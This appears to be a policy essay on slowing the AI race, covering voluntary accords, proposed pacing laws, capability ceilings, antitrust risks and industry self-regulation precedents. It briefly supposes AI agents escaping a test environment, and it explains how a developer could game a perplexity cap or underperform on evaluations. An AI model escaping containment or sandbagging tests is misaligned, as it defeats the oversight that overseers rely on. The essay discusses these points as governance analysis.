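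Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. In the earlier example, a month with the best model earned a developer an extra $2 billion. If the developer could gain that month by breaking a promise and had an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to make the breach unprofitable. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that AI shares fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, so investors may even punish restraint. The law offers a little help, since a listed company that falsely told investors it had hired an auditor could face a fraud claim, though the claim would punish the false statement rather than the racing.

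The accord also began with the companies it is meant to restrain. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated the draft and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies didn't sign. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the signatories promised to meet regularly to work on common standards. A text that rivals can all accept is unlikely to restrict any of them much, though it may make a stricter one easier to negotiate.

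#### Promises that rivals can't see

Some of the government's other arrangements with AI companies are secret. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. Anthropic has made separate commitments to the government. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that their terms are undisclosed, and that the government could reimpose controls it earlier placed on the company but has not said what would count as a breach.

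Anthropic therefore faces a serious threat, which the accord lacks. But the arrangement does little to build trust between rivals. OpenAI can't be reassured by a promise it hasn't read, and it has no obligation to make a similar one. Secrecy also makes the kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh studied harder to sustain, because rivals can't see each other's progress.

### The Paris Call

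Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to another Next Web report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

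The alerts could be useful even though nobody has to slow down. If one company's agents find a way out of a test environment, a prompt warning lets the others close the same gap. The company sending it may be somewhat embarrassed but loses little commercially. The promise of outside testing "where appropriate" is much weaker, because a company in a hurry can decide that it isn't appropriate this time.

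OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, Google and Meta signed only the American one, and Microsoft signed only the French one. These gaps would matter much more if either group of signatories agreed to slow down.

### Amodei's proposed law

In September, Amodei (2026) set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are meant to make any promise about pace verifiable. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

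In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

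Suppose a company builds a stronger model every 120 days, each with help from the one before. If all work on the next model stopped during a waiting period, a 60-day wait would cut the company's output from about three models a year to two, and a 90-day wait would cut it to about 1.7. Anthropic's own experimental wait of 14 days would cut it to 2.7. The true effect would be smaller, because staff could continue other research and work with older models.

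A law could bind every developer in the country and punish those that broke it, which would address two weaknesses of the voluntary agreements. It would also resemble the common rule in Gan's model, which reduced danger much more than one lab's restraint did. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. A 90-day wait could in theory use up the three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model in one generation. The loss would probably be smaller, because some Chinese developers learn from American models and would have to wait longer for them. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese developers directly.

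Mowshowitz, a critic who wants stricter measures, supports much of this plan in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) but finds Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, a law that raised every company to Anthropic's level would stop the race to the bottom without making AI safe enough.

### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a series of limits that a lab could pass only by first showing, at each one, that its safeguards were adequate. Such limits would slow the race only if the safeguards took time, and would change little if every lab could meet the condition in a week.

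The proposal also needs a measure of capability, which was a weak point in OpenAI's earlier plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company's June proposal for governing frontier AI was far more specific about overriding state laws than about its methods of measurement, its thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing.

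OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the actual next three words in a sentence. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model predicts as well as if it had narrowed each word down to four equally likely choices. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

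Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A developer could easily evade a limit on capability by mixing a model's real predictions, half and half, with a uniform guess among 100,000 possible words. In the example, this would raise the perplexity from 4 to almost 8. The model's top-ranked word would still be the same every time, so the developer could remove the uniform guess after the test and restore the model's full abilities. An evaluator inside the company could catch this, which is another reason a limit on capability needs people who can inspect more than the final score.

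Kaplan's other objection is harder to address with inspections. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage labs to use more reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused that kind of training after the Hugging Face incident, so the limit might push labs toward a method that has already caused trouble.

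A set of difficult tasks that no lab had seen would be a better measure, though labs could deliberately do badly on it. Using several measures would make cheating harder, because a developer would have to distort all of them consistently. Still, the exchange is mildly encouraging, because two close rivals published data they would normally guard and argued about how to measure a limit. They would have little reason to do that if neither took the idea seriously.

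### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

In autumn 2026, officials described more agreement between the United States and China than the two governments put in writing. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei's November essay welcomes the channel, citing a White House fact sheet. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported soon afterwards that Trump had turned down wider cooperation.

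The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Neither government therefore has a written commitment on this point to hold the other to.

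They have been more willing to sign texts about growth. In September, both endorsed non-binding G20 principles that favour light regulation and close work with industry. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), from the same month, opens with AI's promise for productivity and industry.

An incident channel may be the most useful item on paper. It places no limits on either side, but if an American agent accidentally attacked a Chinese network, officials could explain before Beijing treated the attack as deliberate. That would help prevent a spiral in which a false alarm makes both sides defect.

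A limit on speed would be much harder to negotiate. Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for now, because China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty. It expects durable rules to emerge only after a crisis, if at all. As *The Manhattan Trap* suggested, inspectors could count data centres without access to model weights. But Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in capability has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power, and satellites can't detect improvements in algorithms.

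### Restraint as collusion

Competitors who agree to make less of something usually do it for money. Suppose four AI companies each spend $5 billion on a new model every six months. If they all agreed to release one every nine months, each would save about $3.3 billion a year without losing customers to the others. They could also keep prices high on their existing models for longer. The agreement would be profitable even if the extra three months made nobody safer, and customers couldn't tell whether the companies' main motive was safety or profit.

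In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for an agreement between rivals. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public, because Congress has already decided in its favour.

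An agreement can even lower safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. All three had the technology to do better. If leading AI developers write their own minimum standards, they could similarly agree that nobody needs to exceed them.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers paid for steadily improving products, so a secret deal to slow down would deprive them of some of what they paid for.

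The subscribers' case has two difficulties. Courts require more evidence of an agreement than several companies saying or doing similar things, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for a new rule, even one that would reduce competition. The calls for government action in September look more like lobbying than a cartel. A private deal would be riskier. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September called on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. If the labs negotiated one without a law supporting it, the next group of subscribers would have a much stronger case.

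Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance leaves the law in force, so it can't protect a cartel, but it also doesn't bind courts or stop customers from suing. Congress could choose something in between, as it has for joint research since 1984. Companies that register their joint projects with the government face smaller damages if a court later finds against them.

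#### Keeping smaller rivals out

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks was accusing Anthropic of using regulation to protect itself. Critics can point to the timing, since the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business (Stokel-Walker, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, 2026).

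Rules can favour large companies even if nobody designs them to. If audits, risk reports and embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. A start-up might sell itself to a larger rival in response, which would weaken the competition that is supposed to protect customers.

An exemption for small companies helps, but it leaves a gap if it is based on revenue, which is a poor measure of danger. The law firm Haug Partners describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require plans for catastrophic risks only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a very powerful model and be exempt, while a company with $501 million in sales from a harmless model might have to comply. A threshold based on what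 a model can do would work better, though it would bring back the problem of measurement.

### Agreeing on safety and competing on products

Askell and colleagues answer the charge of collusion by arguing that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. US airlines share reports of near misses and still compete for passengers. AI companies could likewise share incident reports, methods for testing models and research on keeping them under control, without discussing prices, customers or launch dates.

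The reply is less convincing for agreements about speed, because AI companies compete partly on speed. The form of the limit matters. Suppose a rule forbids a launch until outside evaluators have confirmed that a model won't help with a biological weapon. A company that solves the problem in four weeks can then launch after four weeks, so being good at safety gives it an advantage. A rule that forbids everyone to launch before March protects the slowest company, and nobody gains by finishing early. There is good reason for competition law to treat the first kind of rule more leniently, but the second kind does more to remove the pressure to rush.

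This is the main argument for a law. A public authority would decide the pace after hearing from customers and smaller companies, and the leading labs would not have to trust one another's private promises. Sacks's complaint would also apply to a law, because those labs would still lobby over the details.

The labs' requests are therefore evidence of their motives. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. A company mainly seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. OpenAI's June proposal, whose most developed part was overriding state laws, better fits the charge of regulatory capture. But even a sincere proposal can shut out small rivals, so legislators would still need to consider who would bear its costs.

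### Nuclear power and chemicals

Two older industries tried to police themselves after disasters. They differed in what happened to companies that ignored the rules.

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO's inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit and grade each plant. Its president reports the grades to the heads of all the utilities at a private meeting, where a bad result is humiliating. The industry's insurer has also used the grades in setting premiums, so poor performance costs money.

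Joseph Rees studied the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. Rees found that shared danger and embarrassment weren't always enough to make a plant improve. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and senior executives left. Rees compared the regulator to a gorilla in the closet, because INPO's members knew it was there even when it did nothing.

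The industry's safety record improved greatly in the following decades. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside the scheme for comparison, and the regulator became stricter at the same time.

Unlike AI companies, most of the utilities were also regional monopolies with regulated prices, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to avoid a fault. Still, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found no sign that plants became less safe when they moved into competitive electricity markets. An unplanned shutdown is expensive for a plant that sells its power on the market, so the plant often has a financial reason to be careful. AI developers often have the same reason to prevent faults that hurt their own customers.

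The chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other matters, but for many years they mostly assessed themselves. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. The association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes, so a member could benefit from the scheme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

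In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the scheme. But in a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69%.

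One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Advice from other members is enough to help a company avoid harm to itself, but only a penalty will make it spend money on protecting other people. If this also holds for AI, voluntary agreements should do most to prevent failures that embarrass developers or drive away customers, and least to reduce the hazard externality.

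The White House Accord's inspections are closer to INPO's, but its penalties are closer to Responsible Care's. It uses outside auditors, which is better than self-assessment. But if a company ignores a serious fault that an auditor reports, no American regulator has a clear duty to act on the report, whereas the nuclear commission could have acted on INPO's. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, so signatories have little reason to fear that a regulator will step in.

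### A delay that costs something

We can tell that an agreement between rivals holds when a company that could have gone ahead waits because of it and loses something by waiting. Hiring an auditor is weak evidence, because the company gives up little by doing so.

Anthropic recently delayed training its next model without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the main stage of training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, though no security incident had forced it to. Amodei, the CEO, called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when disappointing investors could have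 been expensive.

The six-week delay is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes sacrifice speed, if training really could have started earlier. Only people inside the company know whether the chips and data were ready. Embedded evaluators could check the internal schedule and publish what they find. Even then, the delay wouldn't show how strong the accord is, because the accord didn't require it.

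The accord's first serious test could come in 2027. An auditor might find a fault in a company's model that would endanger the public but not the company's customers, just as a rival is about to launch a competing model. If the company delays its model until the auditor is satisfied, the agreement will have changed the company's behavior. If it launches on time and promises to fix the fault later, the other signatories will learn that they can do the same.

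An absence of bad news would prove much less. If auditors examined 24 models over two years, and one model in ten had a serious fault that a competent audit would reveal, the chance of 24 clean reports would be only about 8%. A perfect record would therefore be a reason to check the auditors, perhaps by giving a second team some of the same models without telling it the first team's findings.
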